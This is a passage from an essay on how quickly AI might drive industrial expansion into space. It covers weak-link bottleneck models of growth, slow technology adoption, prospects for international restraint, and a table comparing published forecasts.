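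The Weinersmiths' argument is convincing about human cities and fairly convincing about industry on Mars, at least until industry runs short of some resource nearer Earth. It is much weaker for machines in Earth orbit, where Starlink already earns billions. The best test would be whether a customer with no stake in the launch company pays full price for orbital computing. A government contract for a Moon base wouldn't count against their argument, since they already expect governments to pay for such things.

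### A few slow steps set the pace

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but expects large gains only after it has automated the vast majority of such "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources. In the long run, that limit is a reason to expand into space, where both are plentiful.

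Jones and Tonetti give a formula for what happens to output when machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes:

Gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that went to those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, it can't do so at all. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth. At σ = 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. Even perfect automation of 95% of tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3.

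Binder's figure for the same case was 20-fold, mostly because he assumes that the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, which the formula rules out. Jones and Tonetti's model can also include this movement. In that case, if people initially did every task and were equally good at all of them, the exponent becomes 1 / (1 − σ), and output rises 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

The speed of space expansion depends a lot on whether extra workers can help with the step that remains. More technicians, human or robotic, could inspect more boosters at once, but they couldn't shorten a public comment period or bring forward the next launch window to Mars.

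The model's forecasts also depend on how quickly machines improve compared with people. If the gap grows by 3.6% a year, as it has across private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the gap grows by 9.5% a year, as in the computer industry, economic growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (The 13% for 2040 that Bayesian Investor quotes may come from another version of the paper.) In most of these cases, weak links only delay fast growth. They keep growth slow permanently only if some step can never be automated.

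Coey replies that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, even though companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottleneck. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour. Both changes would speed up growth, though he hasn't built the revised model.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches much higher growth by assuming faster AI. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is, and it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which matters most for rockets. In its model, physical tasks still hold back research.

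Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AGI can't be developed in isolation from real-world use, in which case slow adoption would also slow AI development.

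Binder answers that AGI would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because an employer could give it a job. He adds that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The space industry is also unusually concentrated, with one company launching most of the world's tonnage. That company could adopt AI throughout its operations without waiting for thousands of others, although its suppliers and regulators might take longer. The slow-diffusion argument therefore applies better to the whole economy than to launch, and in either case it mainly supports a late start to expansion.

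A rocket company's accounts could help show how much the weak links limit launches. If AI makes design nearly free and the company's spending shifts heavily to inspection, testing and licensing while its launch rate barely rises, Jones is right about rockets. Coey is right if those steps also get faster and cheaper within a few years.

### People choose restraint

Governments could stop expansion by law or treaty, or by pausing the AI that would drive it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its head, Malo Bourgon, discusses precedents for restraint in nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and the editing of human embryos in a conversation with Clearer Thinking. Forethought says people may choose not to pursue explosive industrial growth beyond a certain point.

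Space industry could give the public specific reasons to object. Old satellites release aluminium oxide into the upper atmosphere when they burn up, and Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital data centers would release 30 to 70 times as much as the satellite networks now planned. If that turned out to damage the ozone layer, governments might ban re-entry on that scale, and operators would have to move old satellites to higher orbits instead.

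Binder doubts that restraint can last. If one US state bans the robots, the factories go to the next, and if the United States bans them, China gets the larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. "Someone would say yes," he writes. The cost of abstaining for d years while a rival's output doubles every T years is:

Rival's lead = 2^(d / T)

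If a rival doubles in size every year, it grows fourfold during a two-year pause and 32-fold during a five-year pause. But if doubling takes five years, the rival only doubles during a five-year pause. Restraint is therefore much easier to sustain if the weak-links argument is right, and Binder's reply is strongest if his own growth estimates are right.

The reply is also stronger for limits on robots than for limits on rockets. Countries would be competing for industrial output, so they would lose little from a treaty that limited only space industry, as long as Earth is the cheapest place to produce. Cheating would also be hard to hide, because other countries' satellites can detect every large launch. Nuclear power is a precedent for restraint. Several countries stopped building reactors for decades, and competition didn't force them to resume, partly because they could burn gas and coal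 instead.

Competition could also end if one country outgrew the rest of the world, a possibility Forethought discusses. A country that produced a quarter of world output and doubled its output every year would overtake all other countries combined in about 20 months if they grew by 3% a year. That country could then expand into space, or stop everyone else from doing so, without fearing a rival.

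Restraint would keep space industry small only if it lasted, and if it broke down, expansion would just start later. The blocked data-center projects could help show which outcome is more likely. If most of that $98 billion was eventually spent in the next county or state, Binder is right about local bans. Evidence on treaties would take longer to get. The most useful sign would be governments accepting inspections before any of them had a large lead.

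### Published timings

| Source | What it dates | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | Near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology | A year or two after superhuman AIs start inventing technology |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Launching a project to settle the reachable universe | Within decades |
| Forethought | Orbital data centers as much or most of new computing | Credibly during the 2030s, without transformative AI |
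| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry case | Explosive economic growth | Before 2060, if people become unnecessary |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects of AI in general | Over decades |
| Weinersmith and Weinersmith | Human settlements in space | Probably centuries |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different developments. The Weinersmiths could be right about cities even if robots fill Earth orbit with computers. Only Cotra's forecast is about space technology after superhuman AI, and it gives a date for inventing a spacecraft, which might come long before anyone builds an industry around it.

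No survey seems to have asked when industry will spread into space after transformative AI. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI will manage various cognitive tasks and how widely people will use it. The median answers imply that AI will make GDP about 8% higher by 2030, but the survey didn't cover space. A useful survey would ask separately for a starting date, a doubling time and a ceiling, since two people who predict the same tonnage for 2050 may disagree about all three.
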